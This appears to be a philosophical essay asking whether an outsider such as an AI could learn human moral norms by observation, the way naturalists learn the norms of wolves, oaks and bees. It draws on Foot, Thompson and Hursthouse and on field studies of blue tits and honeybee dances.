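# Could an Outsider Learn Human Norms the Way a Naturalist Learns a Wolf's?

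## The argument from natural history and the ideas behind it

A natural history describes how one kind of living thing lives. A monograph on the wolf covers how wolves hunt, mate, rear pups and hold a pack together, and one on the white oak covers its roots, leaves and acorns and the soils it needs. The people who write such books are not wolves or oaks, and no one considers that a flaw in the books. A careful reader learns not only what particular wolves and oaks have done, but also how to tell a healthy wolf from a lame one and a thriving oak from a blighted one.

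An outsider, meaning an inquirer who does not share the life under study, would write the matching book about humans. This could be a Martian zoologist or an AI system. Much of the book would cover unremarkable facts, such as what humans eat, how long their young depend on them, and how many teeth they have. The open question is whether it could also contain ethics, stating that a sound human keeps promises and looks after children as matter-of-factly as it states the number of teeth.

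Neo-Aristotelian naturalism, a school of moral philosophy, makes it look possible for an outsider to learn human norms the way a naturalist learns a wolf's. It holds that moral goodness in a human being is the same sort of thing as soundness in any other organism. In *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, Parisa Moosavi explains that justice and benevolence are good in humans because they enable us to flourish as humans, just as deep roots are good in an oak because they enable it to flourish as an oak. The view goes back to Aristotle, and its modern form took shape in Britain from the 1950s.

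### "Good" and the noun it goes with

Peter Geach laid the logical groundwork in *Good and Evil* (1956). "That is a red car" splits into two claims, that the thing is red and that it is a car, which two people could establish separately. One might see a red object in the distance, while a sharper-sighted but colour-blind friend sees that it is a car. Nobody can find out that something is a good car by pooling information in this way. "Good" works like "big". A big flea is not a big animal, and to know what "big" or "good" means in a given case, one has to know what kind of thing is being described.

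Geach's opponents at Oxford replied that the features of a good knife differ from those of a good stomach, so the constant part of the meaning of "good" must be commendation, not description. Geach answered that no single number can be multiplied by every number to give its square, yet "square of" is not ambiguous, and each number has a definite square. In the same way, he argued, once it is clear what an A is, what counts as a good A does not depend on anyone's tastes. Geach admitted that getting from "man" to "good man" is much harder than getting from "knife" to "good knife". He thought philosophers could overcome the difficulty, but he did not try to spell out what a good human action is.

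Elizabeth Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, came to the human species through a different argument. She urged philosophers to give up the special moral "ought", which she regarded as a leftover from belief in a divine lawgiver, and then considered other possible sources of norms. She was unimpressed by the norms of a society, given what they can be like, and by laws of nature, which might lead someone "to eat the weaker". (These are also what an outside observer would find easiest to write down.) She was more sympathetic to looking for norms in human virtues. Man has a certain number of teeth, meaning the number for the species and not the average among men. She suggested that perhaps man also "has" certain virtues in that sense.

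She cautioned that the species would have to be considered "not just biologically" but as a creature that thinks and chooses. She also warned of a "huge gap" in philosophy at this point, which only an account of human nature, human action, virtue and above all human flourishing could fill.

### Foot's natural goodness and Hursthouse's version

Philippa Foot, Anscombe's colleague at Somerville College, Oxford, tried to supply part of that account in *Natural Goodness* (2001). In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Alex Voorhoeve (2009), she traced her motive to 1945, when news of the concentration camps reached Oxford. She decided then that morality could not be just the expression of an attitude, because a dispute with a Nazi would end in a stand-off with nobody in the wrong. She held this conviction for decades without a theory to back it. She found a new starting point in plants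 and animals, with help from her graduate student Michael Thompson, who had noticed that the sentence "Humans have 32 teeth" does not mean that all humans do, that most do, or merely that some do.

Thompson calls statements of this sort natural-historical judgements. They are general statements about a kind of living thing, and they can be true even if most individuals do not fit them. "The bobcat has four legs" would stay true, in Moosavi's example, if most bobcats lost a leg in accidents, and each three-legged animal would be defective. A few more terms follow from this one:

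- A life form is the kind that such judgements describe, such as wolf, white oak or human, understood as a way of living that its members share.
- The natural history of a life form is the connected system of true natural-historical judgements about it.
- Natural goodness and natural defect are an individual's soundness or failing, measured by its own life form and not by anyone's use for it. A pig that is good for eating is not thereby a good pig in this sense.

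Not every departure from type is a defect. A peacock needs its bright tail to attract a mate, so a drab peacock is defective. The blue patch on a blue tit's head has no such role, as far as Foot knew, so a blue tit without one would merely be odd. She conceded to Voorhoeve that teeth were not the best example by this test, since people chew well enough with fewer than 32.

Voorhoeve sets out Foot's procedure in two parts. One group of statements describes the life cycle of the species, including how it grows, maintains itself and reproduces. Another describes the means this particular species uses, such as how it feeds and defends itself. Together they yield norms for individuals. Foot told Julian Baggini in the interview *The Natural* that a hedgehog that ran from a predator would be defective, because hedgehogs do not defend themselves by running, and that a deer that made itself as small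 as possible would be defective too. Levy (2009) points out in an account of Foot that a slow deer is defective even on a day when the swift one, by bad luck, runs into a trap. The defect also does not have to hurt the animal that has it. A honeybee that does not dance, for example, may never suffer for it. This matters for ethics because many moral failings harm other people.

Foot then applied the scheme to humans. Just as deer need swiftness, humans need temperance, because they can know that drink is bad for them and can hold back. She saw no reason to treat these as different kinds of need. She also argued that because human infants are helpless, a human who does not look after their children is defective, just as a human with bad sight is. In the interview *Philippa Foot*, she told Rick Lewis that the book's main idea was that vice is a form of natural defect, and recalled once opening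 a lecture by saying that moral philosophy should begin with plants.

She did distinguish a moral part of human goodness, which concerns the will and what a person takes as a reason for acting. She also allowed that urban foxes need speed less than country foxes do, and that human needs vary somewhat with time and place, but she found that people everywhere need courage, temperance and wisdom. An outsider writing a monograph on humans would have to separate the local needs from the general ones.

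Rosalind Hursthouse's version, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), is more systematic. She evaluates social animals by their contribution to four ends: individual survival, continuance of the species, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the social group. She then applies the same four ends to human character. This approach is attractive for an outsider because a list of ends looks like something one could use when observing humans in the field.

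### The argument in steps

Put together, these ideas suggest the following argument.

1. The natural history of a species contains standards, and whoever knows it can tell a sound member of the species from a defective one.
2. Outsiders establish such standards by observation, as humans have done for wolves, bees and oaks.
3. Humans are living things and have a life form of their own.
4. The standards of the human life form include moral ones, because virtue is a natural goodness in humans and vice a natural defect.
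5. Therefore an outsider could establish moral standards for humans by observation.

The claim that natural histories contain standards comes from Thompson and Foot, and ordinary field biology supports the claim that outsiders can establish those standards. Few people would deny that humans have a life form, but many philosophers would deny that moral standards belong to it, and they would reject the argument at that step. The argument is more awkward for those who agree with Foot, because they accept the premises but most of them do not accept the conclusion. Foot herself did not think that empirical investigation could discover how to evaluate human reasoning, choice and action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018).

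Her position was consistent. The conclusion follows only if observation can reveal the norms of every life form as it does those of wolves, and zoologists' success with wolves does not guarantee that. But anyone who wants to make an exception for humans needs to explain how humans differ.

No philosopher appears to have made this argument about AI explicitly, so the version here is reconstructed from the premises of Foot, Hursthouse and Thompson. Two recent works come near it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI should actively help humans flourish, and reviews theories on which a good life consists of happiness, satisfied desires or the excellent exercise of human capacities. Its subject is what AI should promote. In *A for Artificial, but Also Alien*, Marius Dorobantu (2024) considers what virtues a strong AI might have of its own, rather than what it could know about ours.

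### Predicting, stating and being moved

"The system has learned human norms" could mean three different things: it can predict what humans will do, it can correctly state what a sound human does, or it is moved by human norms in its own conduct. The argument from natural history is only about stating the norms correctly.

It is possible to predict individual animals well without correctly describing their species, and vice versa. Someone might do well to bet that the next bobcat to walk out of a wood full of traps will have three legs, but would be wrong to write "the bobcat has three legs" in a field guide. A naturalist may know exactly how a sound wolf hunts and have no idea what the wolf in front of them will do tonight. Likewise, a system could forecast human lying very accurately without having learned whether lying is a defect.

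A person can also know a norm without being moved by it. Geach observed that someone who did not care "two pins" about cricket but understood the game could say perfectly well what a good batting wicket is. Anscombe makes the same point about a plant. It needs a certain environment whatever the gardener wants, but the thought of that need will affect what the gardener does only if the gardener wants the plant to flourish. She adds that the thought of a need is more closely tied to wanting when the need is one's own, because a person must sometimes want what they judge they need. An outsider's relation to human needs resembles the gardener's relation to the plant's needs.

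Geach's explanation of why ethics moves people has a similar consequence. He asks why an adulterer should be deterred by learning that adultery is a bad human act, and answers that everyone has to choose how to act, so a verdict on ways of acting bears on everyone's desires. This reason would not seem to apply to an inquirer that is not choosing how to live as a human. It could write an accurate book on human virtue without caring about virtue, much as a poacher can judge an elephant's health as well as a warden can.

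One objection to Foot looks less threatening once these achievements are separated. Critics say that a thing can have an internal standard even if it isn't true that it ought to meet that standard. Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot Without Achilles' Heel*, give the example "All these land mines are defective, and this is how they should be." This is a serious problem for Foot, who needs humans to have reason to be good humans. It does much less damage to the outsider's book, since an inspector can sort working mines from duds without an opinion on whether there should be any mines.

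Geach's cricket case, however, requires the indifferent person to understand fully how the game works. Geach says elsewhere in the essay that someone who does not know what hygrometers are for does not really know what "good hygrometer" means. So the outsider does not need to care about human life but does need to understand it. The serious doubts about the argument concern whether observation could ever give an outsider enough of that understanding.

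### Two replies

According to the first reply, nobody can read off the norms of a rational animal from its behaviour, that is, infer them from how members of its kind are observed to act without already relying on views about how they ought to live. Foot thought that reason brings a "sea change" in how we evaluate a species. Other animals go for the good thing they see, whereas human beings "go for what they see as good".

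Her own example is reproduction. Inability to reproduce is a defect in a human, as it is in an oak, but that does not make it a defect to choose childlessness or even celibacy. A botanist who finds that a mature oak never sets acorns has found something wrong with the tree, while an outsider who finds a childless human has not yet found anything wrong. The outsider would have to learn whether the person chose this, why, and whether the reasons were good. It is hard to see how more observation would settle that last question.

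Some defenders of the view go further. They hold that humans know their own life form partly from within, as "the life-form I bear", in the phrase that Moosavi reports, and that this knowledge draws on a self-interpretation that falls outside science. If so, an outsider lacks something that no quantity of data would replace. One common version of the reply, which appeals to the need for a prior conception of the human life form, does not set humans apart. Neo-Aristotelians also say that naturalists see every individual organism, including wolves and oaks, in the light of a prior conception of its kind, and field biologists still manage to study them. The reply therefore has to rest on something special about acting for reasons or about knowing oneself.

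The second reply is that Hursthouse's four ends do not work for humans as they do for wolves. John Hare, a philosopher who defends a divine command theory of ethics, objects that the list gives no way to explain why only some dispositions to pursue these ends are good, as Moral Apologetics reports in *John Hare's God's Command, Section 4.4.2*. A gangster and a decent neighbour may both stay alive, raise children, enjoy themselves and keep their circle in good order.

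Foot's remarks about pleasure add to the difficulty, although she did not intend them to. She asked Voorhoeve to imagine someone who had enabled Frederick and Rosemary West, who murdered and abused children, to go on getting their pleasures. That person, she said, would not have benefited the Wests. If she was right, an observer recording human enjoyment would need a moral view before knowing which enjoyments to count. Counting only the biological ends of survival and offspring does not help either. Critics of the school, including Chrisoula Andreou, Elijah Millgram and Scott Woodcock, argue that virtues defined in that way would license conduct that almost everyone finds objectionable. A human who tried to derive ethics from the four ends alone would face the same problem as a Martian.

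## How a naturalist gets from specimens to a standard

Before weighing these two replies about humans, it helps to see how observation could yield a standard for an animal whose way of life nobody disputes. In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson imagines a jellyfish expert who visits a distant reef, discovers a new species, writes a monograph on it, and learns to tell sound specimens from damaged ones.

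### The jelly on the reef

The expert first finds a single odd jellyfish. It has many mouths for its size, short tentacles, and a very thin bell (the dome on top) that spreads over the rest of its body like an umbrella. The obvious guess is that something has gone wrong with it. Perhaps it is a cross jelly, a species the expert knows well, and a pollutant in the water has stunted it.

Then more turn up. The reef is full of them, and so is another reef many miles south, too far away for the same pollution to reach. The guess about a deformed cross jelly becomes harder to believe, and the expert eventually concludes that this is a kind of jelly new to science, names it the umbrella jelly, and starts writing a monograph.

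The monograph describes how the umbrella jelly develops from an egg into a polyp and then into a medusa, the adult swimming form. It gives the adult 144 tentacles, each with its own Latin name, much as anatomists name the human bones. It also uses the present tense for every stage, which is peculiar. The umbrella jelly in general "is" an egg, then "is" a polyp, then "is" a medusa, without dates. The expert would say that one particular jelly was a polyp last month and is a medusa now.

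With this knowledge, the expert can see that the first specimen was a healthy umbrella jelly, apart perhaps from a few broken tentacles, and not a badly deformed cross jelly. The expert had examined the animal carefully enough but had judged it against the wrong kind.

Thompson sorts the expert's judgements into five forms, which he labels A to E.

| Form | Thompson's name for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
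| A | Life form attribution | This is an umbrella jelly. |
| B | Natural-historical judgement | The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles. |
| C | Vital description | This jelly is contracting its bell to swim upwards. |
| D | Judgement of natural goodness or badness | This jelly is defective, as an umbrella jelly, in that it lacks a tentacle. |
| E | Judgement of natural standard | An umbrella jelly is defective in its tentacles if it has fewer than 144. |

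The general standards closely follow the natural history. Thompson describes them as the same judgements moved "into an evaluative key". A purely descriptive monograph therefore gives an expert what they need to assess a specimen.

Thompson then makes a claim that matters a great deal for the argument from natural history. The expert filled in all five forms "entirely on the basis of observation", and he explicitly includes the evaluative ones. Nobody had to bring to the reef an opinion about how jellies should live. He adds that much of what people know about humans rests on the same footing, since a dentist's knowledge of teeth does not differ in form from the expert's knowledge of jellies. (He makes an exception for part of what humans know about their own life form, which he thinks they know without observing anyone.)

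The expert does start with the general idea of a life form. Thompson argues that nobody could acquire this idea just by looking at organisms, because seeing something as an organism already requires it. He groups it with very abstract notions such as thing, property and relation. He thinks that radically alien intelligent beings could accept this formal part of his account without changing it, so a Martian zoologist could start as well equipped as a human one.

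### Why the 144 tentacles are not a statistic

Thompson (1995), in *The Representation of Life*, argues that the monograph describes a kind of animal rather than summing up what the expert has counted. The argument starts from wildlife documentaries. A narrator explains that the bobcat gives birth to two to four cubs in spring, while the film shows one mother with three. If those cubs die of distemper, the crew can film a different family in the summer without deceiving anyone, though the same substitution would be a fraud in a biography of a particular bobcat. The narration is about the bobcat as a kind, and the animals on the screen illustrate it.

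The three-legged bobcats have already shown that such a statement need not be true of all members of a kind, or even of most. A real example is the mayfly, which breeds shortly before dying, even though most mayflies die long before they breed. Nor does such a statement report an average. Suppose that nine in ten adult umbrella jellies have all 144 tentacles and the tenth has lost ten to a fish. The average is then 143, but nobody would change the monograph's figure from 144 to 143.

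The eggs are the strongest example. According to the monograph, the umbrella jelly lays hundreds of eggs, and the egg develops into a polyp and then a medusa. Suppose that each adult lays 500 eggs in its life and that the population stays the same size. Each adult then leaves, on average, one adult successor, so only about one egg in 500 completes the life cycle that the monograph describes.

If one egg in ten survived, the population would grow fiftyfold each generation. A thousand jellies would become more than six billion in four generations, and Thompson observes that the seas would soon clog. So if the population is stable, the account of what "the egg" does must be false of nearly every egg. An observer who recorded only what usually happens to these eggs would write that they die young, and would leave out how umbrella jellies live.

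A common repair is to add "other things being equal", so the claim becomes that the egg develops into a medusa if nothing interferes. *The Representation of Life* objects that one must already know the natural history to know what counts as interference. Bobcat cubs waste away if their mother leaves them alone and grow if she nurses them, but her nursing doesn't count as interference. A caterpillar sets off alone and starts eating, and it is no worse off for having no mother around. Only someone who knows how bobcats and caterpillars live can sort these cases, so the added phrase cannot explain what a statement about their way of life means.

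Talk of "normal conditions" has a similar problem. "Water is a liquid" assumes something like room temperature, which is normal for us but not for water. By contrast, if bobcats breed only at certain altitudes, that is a fact about bobcats and belongs in a naturalist's description of them.

Millum (2006), in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, thinks we can use evolutionary biology to identify the normal conditions as those under which a trait developed and functioned when natural selection favoured it. "The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles" would then be an ordinary statement about every umbrella jelly that grows up in such conditions. If this account is right, natural-historical judgements are less unusual than Thompson supposes. Thompson would not accept it, because he takes these judgements to describe how a kind lives and denies that they are hypotheses about its past.

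### A rule that percentages break

Natural-historical judgements also differ from statistics in their logic. If the S is F, and the S is G, then the S is both F and G. For example, if the bobcat has four legs, and the bobcat breeds in spring, then the bobcat has four legs and breeds in spring. Statements about percentages don't follow this rule unless the percentage is 100.

To see why, take any share *p* below 100 per cent and suppose that exactly *p* of all jellies have one feature and exactly *p* have another. The share with both may be as low as 2*p* − 1, or zero if *p* is a half or less, which is always smaller than *p*. If 90 per cent of jellies have each feature, as few as 80 per cent may have both. The combined statement can therefore be false even though both parts are true.

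The shortfall grows with the number of features. Suppose each of the 144 tentacles is intact in 99 per cent of adult jellies, independently of the others. Then most jellies have any given tentacle, but only about 24 per cent (0.99^144) have all 144. The naturalist can still combine the monograph's 144 entries without hesitation, just as a biochemist combines the steps of a long reaction.

Natural-historical judgements can be combined, as "all" statements can, but they allow exceptions, as "most" statements do. *The Representation of Life* concludes that "nobody's perfect", because anyone who keeps combining these judgements will presumably reach a description that is true of the kind but of no member of it, living or dead.

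The rule needs care where members of a species lead different lives. Combining "the honeybee stings" with "the honeybee mates with the queen" describes no actual bee, because workers do the stinging and drones do the mating. Levy argues that Foot needs a separate natural history for each job in the hive. A worker that flees instead of stinging is defective, but a drone that flees is not, since drones have no sting.

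Schwartz (2017), in *Natural Goodness and Normative Evaluation*, defends the standard for the whole species. On this reading, the claim that bees need stings means that bees depend on those that sting, not that every bee should. Whichever view is right, a naturalist has to discover the castes before judging a bee. Otherwise, they could take a drone for a failed worker, repeating the mistake about the cross jelly within a single hive.

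### From the monograph to a verdict

The step from description to evaluation is short. *The Representation of Life* gives it as a rule of inference:

1. The S is F.
2. This S is not F.
3. So this S is defective in that it is not F.

The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles and this one has 143, so this one is defective in that respect. But Land (2019) notes in *Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot* that one feature cannot settle whether an organism is good overall. Otherwise, a rabbit with three legs and excellent eyesight would be both a bad rabbit and a good one.

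Thompson compares this rule with a similar one for oddness: if most A's are F and this A is not F, then this A is odd. If somebody asks what the other A's have to do with this one, the answer is "Not much, really." But the umbrella jelly's way of life has "everything" to do with this jelly, because the expert was already relying on it when describing the animal as a jelly with a tentacle missing.

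Thompson rejects the idea that "the horse has four legs" means that every properly constituted horse has four legs. A sceptic may suspect that it does, and that the first line of the rule yields a verdict only because it already contains a value. But if "properly constituted" covers only what a vet or a breeder looks for, the reading is too narrow, since a natural history includes much that they never check. If it means "as a horse should be in every respect", there has probably never been such a horse, and any claim about such horses would be true by default, including the claim that they have nine legs.

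Thompson prefers to read field guides as collections of facts. Evaluation begins when someone compares an individual with its kind. If he is right, an outsider can write the natural history without the word "ought" and still use that history to find defects.

### The circle between specimen and species

The expert learned about the kind by studying individuals, but the descriptions of those individuals already relied on ideas about the kind. For example, a young medusa that the expert has dissected has never reproduced and never will. The expert can still identify its reproductive organs, but only because other jellies have used theirs to reproduce. Similarly, the bell contracts both when the animal swims and when it reacts to a predator, and it takes some knowledge of umbrella jellies to tell which is happening.

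Even weighing the animal involves deciding that its tentacles are part of it and not parasites. Thompson finds that descriptions throughout biology depend on such judgments. An amoeba reproduces when it divides, but no new human appears when a human cell divides, even though the two processes are so similar that textbooks describe them on the same pages.

The story of the reef suggests that this circle is not a serious problem, because the expert can start describing specimens with a mistaken idea of the species. From the start, the expert recognised a bell and tentacles belonging to some form of jelly life, but was wrong about which form. Later specimens corrected the mistake. Thompson uses the circle, which he does not regard as a flaw in the expert's method, to argue that observation involves the idea of a life form from the beginning.

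The expert's mistake came to light largely because there were many of these jellies, living in two places that did not share a source of pollution. So frequencies can be good evidence for a natural history even though its sentences are not statements of frequency. *The Representation of Life* accepts that many of the features in a natural history must belong to many individuals, but adds that we cannot infer from this how any particular statement relates to the numbers.

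Such evidence can mislead. If a poison had spread through the whole ocean, the expert would have found deformed cross jellies on every reef and named them as a separate kind. But breeding a few of them in clean water would probably have exposed the mistake. The circle therefore looks harmless for anatomy and development, because a wrong idea about the kind eventually conflicts with something the expert can observe. The expert has less reason for confidence when deciding what a part is for.

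### Choosing the features that count

Taken literally, the defect rule counts too many things as defects. Millum gives the example of the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a "lub-dub" sound. A heart that did not pump would be defective, but one that pumped perfectly in silence would be merely unusual. The rule counts both as defective, because pumping and making the sound are both true of hearts in general.

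Foot noticed this gap, which is why she contrasted the blue tit's patch with the peacock's tail. To close it, she let only some natural-historical judgements set standards. Schwartz quotes the question Foot thought a naturalist should ask about a feature: "What part does it play in the life cycle" of the species? An oak's deep roots keep it upright and draw in nutrients. Its leaves also rustle in the wind, but nothing in the oak's life seems to depend on that, so an oak with silent leaves would have nothing wrong with it.

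This sort of function does not require a designer or an intention. *The Representation of Life* points out that when a person does something in order to achieve an end, the end may never come about. But when a naturalist writes that a plant has a certain kind of blossom in order to attract pollinating insects, the naturalist is stating two facts about the species, that it has those blossoms and that they attract the insects. Links of this kind connect the facts in a natural history. For Foot, in effect, a feature with no such link to the life cycle sets no standard.

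Her own example shows how difficult the filter is to use. She called it an assumption that the blue patch has no function, and ornithologists had already given reason to doubt it. Male and female blue tits look the same colour to humans. In *Blue tits are ultraviolet tits*, Hunt, Bennett and colleagues (1998) measured the light reflected by the feathers and found that the crest reflects most strongly at around 352 nanometres. Most birds can see this ultraviolet light, though humans cannot, and the crests of the two sexes differ in it.

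Hunt, Cuthill and colleagues (1999), in *Preferences for ultraviolet partners in the blue tit*, then offered birds a choice between a partner with normal plumage and one whose ultraviolet reflection they had removed. Males significantly preferred females that reflected ultraviolet. Females also tended to prefer males that did, but less strongly.

If the patch helps a blue tit to find a mate, then a blue tit without one is in the same position as a drab peacock. Later work has left the matter unsettled:

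- *Female attractiveness affects paternal investment* (2012) reports an experiment in which researchers reduced the ultraviolet colour of 19 females' crowns by about 13 per cent and left 11 others as controls. Males paired with the altered females provided less food.
- Parker, in *What do we really know about the signalling role of plumage colour*, reviewed the research in 2013 and cast doubt on the idea that the crown signals a bird's quality.
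- *Structural (UV) and carotenoid‐based plumage coloration* (2016) found that parents' investment in their current brood did not vary with crown colour, either their own or their partner's.
- *Offspring plumage coloration as a condition‐dependent signal in the blue tit* (2023) goes no further than saying that the adult crown colour "might function as a sexual signal".

Twenty-five years after the first measurements, specialists still disagreed about whether one patch on the blue tit, a common bird, has a function. This affects how much one can read into the claim that the expert on the reef relied on observation alone, though it does not refute Foot, who needed only an illustration. Watching blue tits with the naked eye would never have revealed the difference between the sexes. Even with instruments, researchers had to alter the birds and see what happened, and repeated experiments produced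 conflicting results.

### Telling a function from a lucky effect

Proof that a feature helps an animal would not be enough to include it in the standard for the species. Land discusses a case invented by the philosopher Reid Blackman, in which one deer escapes its predators by camouflage instead of speed. Like the deer that makes itself small, this deer is still defective on Foot's account, and its colouring helps only by accident. A naturalist therefore has to distinguish the ways a species sustains itself from effects that merely happen to be useful.

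Land finds that asking whether a feature is both helpful to the animal and widespread in its species is an unreliable test of whether it belongs to the species' natural history. The test correctly excludes the camouflage of a single deer, but a common feature could help only by accident. A feature can also belong to a natural history without being common, as the umbrella jelly's eggs show. Land suggests that some human virtues may also be rare.

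In other cases, it is unclear what counts as helping. The sickle-cell trait protects people against malaria, but the same gene can cause serious disease. Female praying mantises sometimes eat the males that mate with them, so what serves reproduction can kill the male. Species also change, and a camouflaged deer might be an early example of a new way of being a deer. Foot dealt with the problem of change by comparing a natural history to a still from a film. Land accepts that answer but adds that naturalists must then assume the species is stable enough for the still to be accurate.

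Millum makes the more general complaint that neither Foot nor Thompson offers "a serious epistemological story" about how anyone comes to know that a natural-historical judgement is true. He proposes to borrow one from evolutionary biology, using the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account of function. Roughly, a trait's function is whatever it did for earlier members of the species that explains why the trait is still there. A sparrow's mottled plumage has the function of camouflage because it hid the sparrow's ancestors from predators and natural selection favoured them for it.

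Biologists can sometimes test a claim of this kind. Many male crickets and katydids give their mates a parcel of food, which might nourish the offspring or simply prolong mating. Millum describes how the biologist Darryl Gwynne studied the evolutionary origins of the parcels and the relation between their size and the transfer of sperm. For most crickets, the parcel's function turned out to be to prolong mating. The evolutionary account also allows for traits that are widespread only as a side effect of another trait that selection favoured. It could therefore provide a principled distinction between functions and accidents, which Land finds missing in Foot.

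Anyone who wants to reach ethics by this route faces a serious problem. Selection can favour genes that spread at the expense of the animal carrying them, and that kind of success does not look like soundness in the animal. Millum himself concludes that Foot's ethics fails after the change, since natural selection is unlikely to have made human beings as virtuous as possible. A follower of Foot might instead treat evolutionary findings as evidence about what a feature does, without accepting them as a definition of function. Much of the work on blue tits fits this approach, because it tests what the crown does for living birds. But evidence of what a feature does now does not show whether it helps by accident.

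These doubts do not undermine ordinary natural history. Land agrees that people know from experience that badgers dig, and that this knowledge supports the judgment that a badger unable to dig is defective. Naturalists can be fairly confident in such judgments because, although they interpret the parts and the whole in light of each other, they can treat survival and reproduction as fixed ends and test their guesses about a badger's claws against them.

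Foot did not think that human good consists only of survival and reproduction. Land argues that if the ends of human life are not fixed in advance, observers would have to infer them from human traits while also judging the traits by them, and observers who began with different assumptions could arrive at different but equally consistent natural histories. Using the simple test for deer instead could give worse results. Conformity and hostility to strangers are common among humans and may well have helped them survive. An outsider who looked only for widespread and useful traits might list both as part of how humans live, and would have to record a person who welcomed strangers as defective in that respect.

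## What observers of oaks, bees and wolves got right and wrong

Thompson's jellyfish expert succeeds in an invented story, but the argument from natural history depends on real outsiders succeeding with real species. Researchers have studied bees and wolves long enough to make serious mistakes about both and correct them. Even oaks, which seem easy to study, leave some room for error.

### What an oak's roots are for

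Lott (2012), in *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?*, returns to the oak's deep roots as a parallel to moral virtue. An oak has no point of view for a botanist to miss, but the botanist also cannot find out what roots are for by asking what the tree is trying to do.

A botanist can compare oaks whose roots work with oaks whose roots have failed. A tree with rotten roots may fall in a storm that its neighbours survive, and a seedling may wither in a dry summer if its roots do not reach moisture. The botanist can also cut some roots and watch what happens to the crown.

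This method can also correct the philosophers' example. In many soils, most of a mature tree's roots lie within about a metre of the surface and spread widely. An oak needs roots that anchor and feed it, but how deep they should go depends on the ground.

The setting also affects the rest of the tree. An oak in an open field tends to grow a short trunk and a broad crown, while one in a crowded wood grows tall and narrow. A botanist who had seen only plantations might think the field oak was stunted. To correct that mistake, the botanist would need to see oaks from elsewhere and guess how light affects their growth.

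### How von Frisch misread the bees and then corrected himself

Honeybees are more difficult because their movements can carry information, which an observer can misinterpret. Karl von Frisch, the Austrian zoologist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973, made this mistake in print. He had watched foragers through the glass of an observation hive and seen two patterns. In the round dance, a bee runs in tight circles, one way and then the other. In the waggle dance, it runs straight while shaking its abdomen, loops back and repeats the run.

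In 1923, von Frisch reported that the round dance meant nectar and the waggle dance meant pollen. He and a student proposed that the waggling flung pollen at the antennae of the bees behind. *Ruth Beutler*, a biographical study of his long-serving assistant, describes how he came to doubt this account. In about 1944, Beutler wanted bees to visit a feeder far from the hive. Von Frisch advised her to save time by feeding them close to the hive, because he expected recruits to find the distant feeder soon too, but they didn't.

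He began new experiments that summer and concluded that the dances differ by distance, not by type of food. Bees use the round dance for food near the hive and the waggle dance for food more than about 50 to 100 metres away. In his earlier experiments, he had mistaken the effect of distance for an effect of food type because he had always put out sugar solution near the hive, while the bees carrying pollen had usually come from farther away.

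The waggle dance also turned out to indicate direction. In his Nobel lecture, *Decoding the Language of the Bee* (1973), von Frisch explained that a run straight up the comb means the food lies in the direction of the sun, and a run 40 degrees to the left of vertical means it lies 40 degrees to the left of the sun. The duration of the waggling run indicates the distance, rising from about half a second for food 200 metres away to about four seconds at 4,500 metres.

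### Do the bees use the code?

A person who knows this code can work out where the food is by watching a dance, but this does not show that other bees do the same. Similarly, a doctor can detect a fever from a flushed face, even though the flush does not exist to inform doctors. To write "the honeybee dances to direct others to food" in a monograph, von Frisch needed evidence about the bees recruited by the dance.

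Karl von Frisch got some of his evidence about the bees' dance by laying out scented plates without food. In one experiment, marked bees visited a feeder 600 metres from the hive, where the syrup was at first too weak to make them dance. He then switched to strong syrup with a little scent and counted the recruits that arrived at plates with the same scent, arranged in a fan 550 metres from the hive. In another experiment, the feeder was two kilometres away and the plates stood at different distances along the same line. He found that recruits kept closely to the direction and distance indicated by the dance.

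From 1967, the American biologist Adrian Wenner and collaborators argued that bees find food by smell alone, a dispute that *The Bee Battles* (2005) recounts. Von Frisch answered by turning a hive on its side and screening off the sky. Without gravity or the sky to guide them, the dancers pointed in all directions, and many recruits visited scented plates on all four sides of the hive. He then set the hive upright without changing the scents in the field. Within about ten minutes the recruits were flying towards the feeder, 230 metres away, and soon none came to the plates on the other three sides.

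This is strong evidence, but von Frisch could only count the bees that landed at a scented plate and could not watch them fly there. Menzel and Daumer (2025), in *Karl von Frisch*, think he could not completely rule out smell because he needed scented bait.

In *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, Riley, Greggers, Menzel and colleagues (2005) fitted recruits with small transponders and tracked their whole flights by radar, with no scent at the feeder. They also moved some recruits before releasing them, which separates two explanations that otherwise predict the same flight.

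One bee had followed a dance for a feeder 200 metres east of the hive. The researchers released it about 300 metres south of the hive. The feeder was now about 360 metres to the north-east, so a bee homing in on the food should have flown that way. This bee instead followed the dance's directions from the release point, flying 200 metres due east to a patch of mown meadow with no food and no other bees. It searched there for a while, returned to the release point and then flew home.

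So about 80 years passed between the first description of the dances and a convincing account of what recruits do with them. Researchers didn't need to know what following a dance is like for a bee, but they did need some way to detect what bees detect, and humans are poorly equipped for that. Von Frisch noticed that his bees danced correctly when they could see only a small patch of blue sky and not the sun. He put a polarising filter over the comb, and when he turned the filter, the dances turned by a matching angle. Bees can see the polarisation of skylight, which is invisible to us.

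Some apparent faults also turned out to be normal behavior. At certain hours, all the dancing bees pointed somewhat to the left or right of the food. The error was the same every time researchers repeated the conditions, and it disappeared when von Frisch's colleagues screened out the earth's magnetic field. An observer who compared one dancer with the map would have called it inaccurate, although any healthy bee would have danced the same way in that place at that hour.

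### Bees without teachers

Biologists long assumed that the waggle dance was wholly innate. *A Method for Studying Social Signal Learning of the Waggle Dance* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of an experiment that tested this assumption by raising bees with nobody to copy. The experiment was published in *Science* the same year.

The researchers set up five experimental colonies, each with a queen and 2,800 workers that were all one day old. Five control colonies each had 200 marked newcomers among 2,600 bees of all ages. The researchers trained foragers from each colony to visit a feeder 150 metres away, filmed the first dances of five bees per colony, and filmed the same bees again 20 days later. The bees were nine or ten days old, on average, when they first danced.

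The castaways, as Milius (2023) calls them in *Honeybees waggle to communicate*, danced spontaneously but badly. In ordinary hives, the most extreme angles in a set of six waggle runs differed by a little over 30 degrees. For some castaways the difference was more than 50 degrees, and for one bee more than 60. The castaways also waggled about five times per run, compared with about 3.5 in ordinary hives, which overstated the distance to the food.

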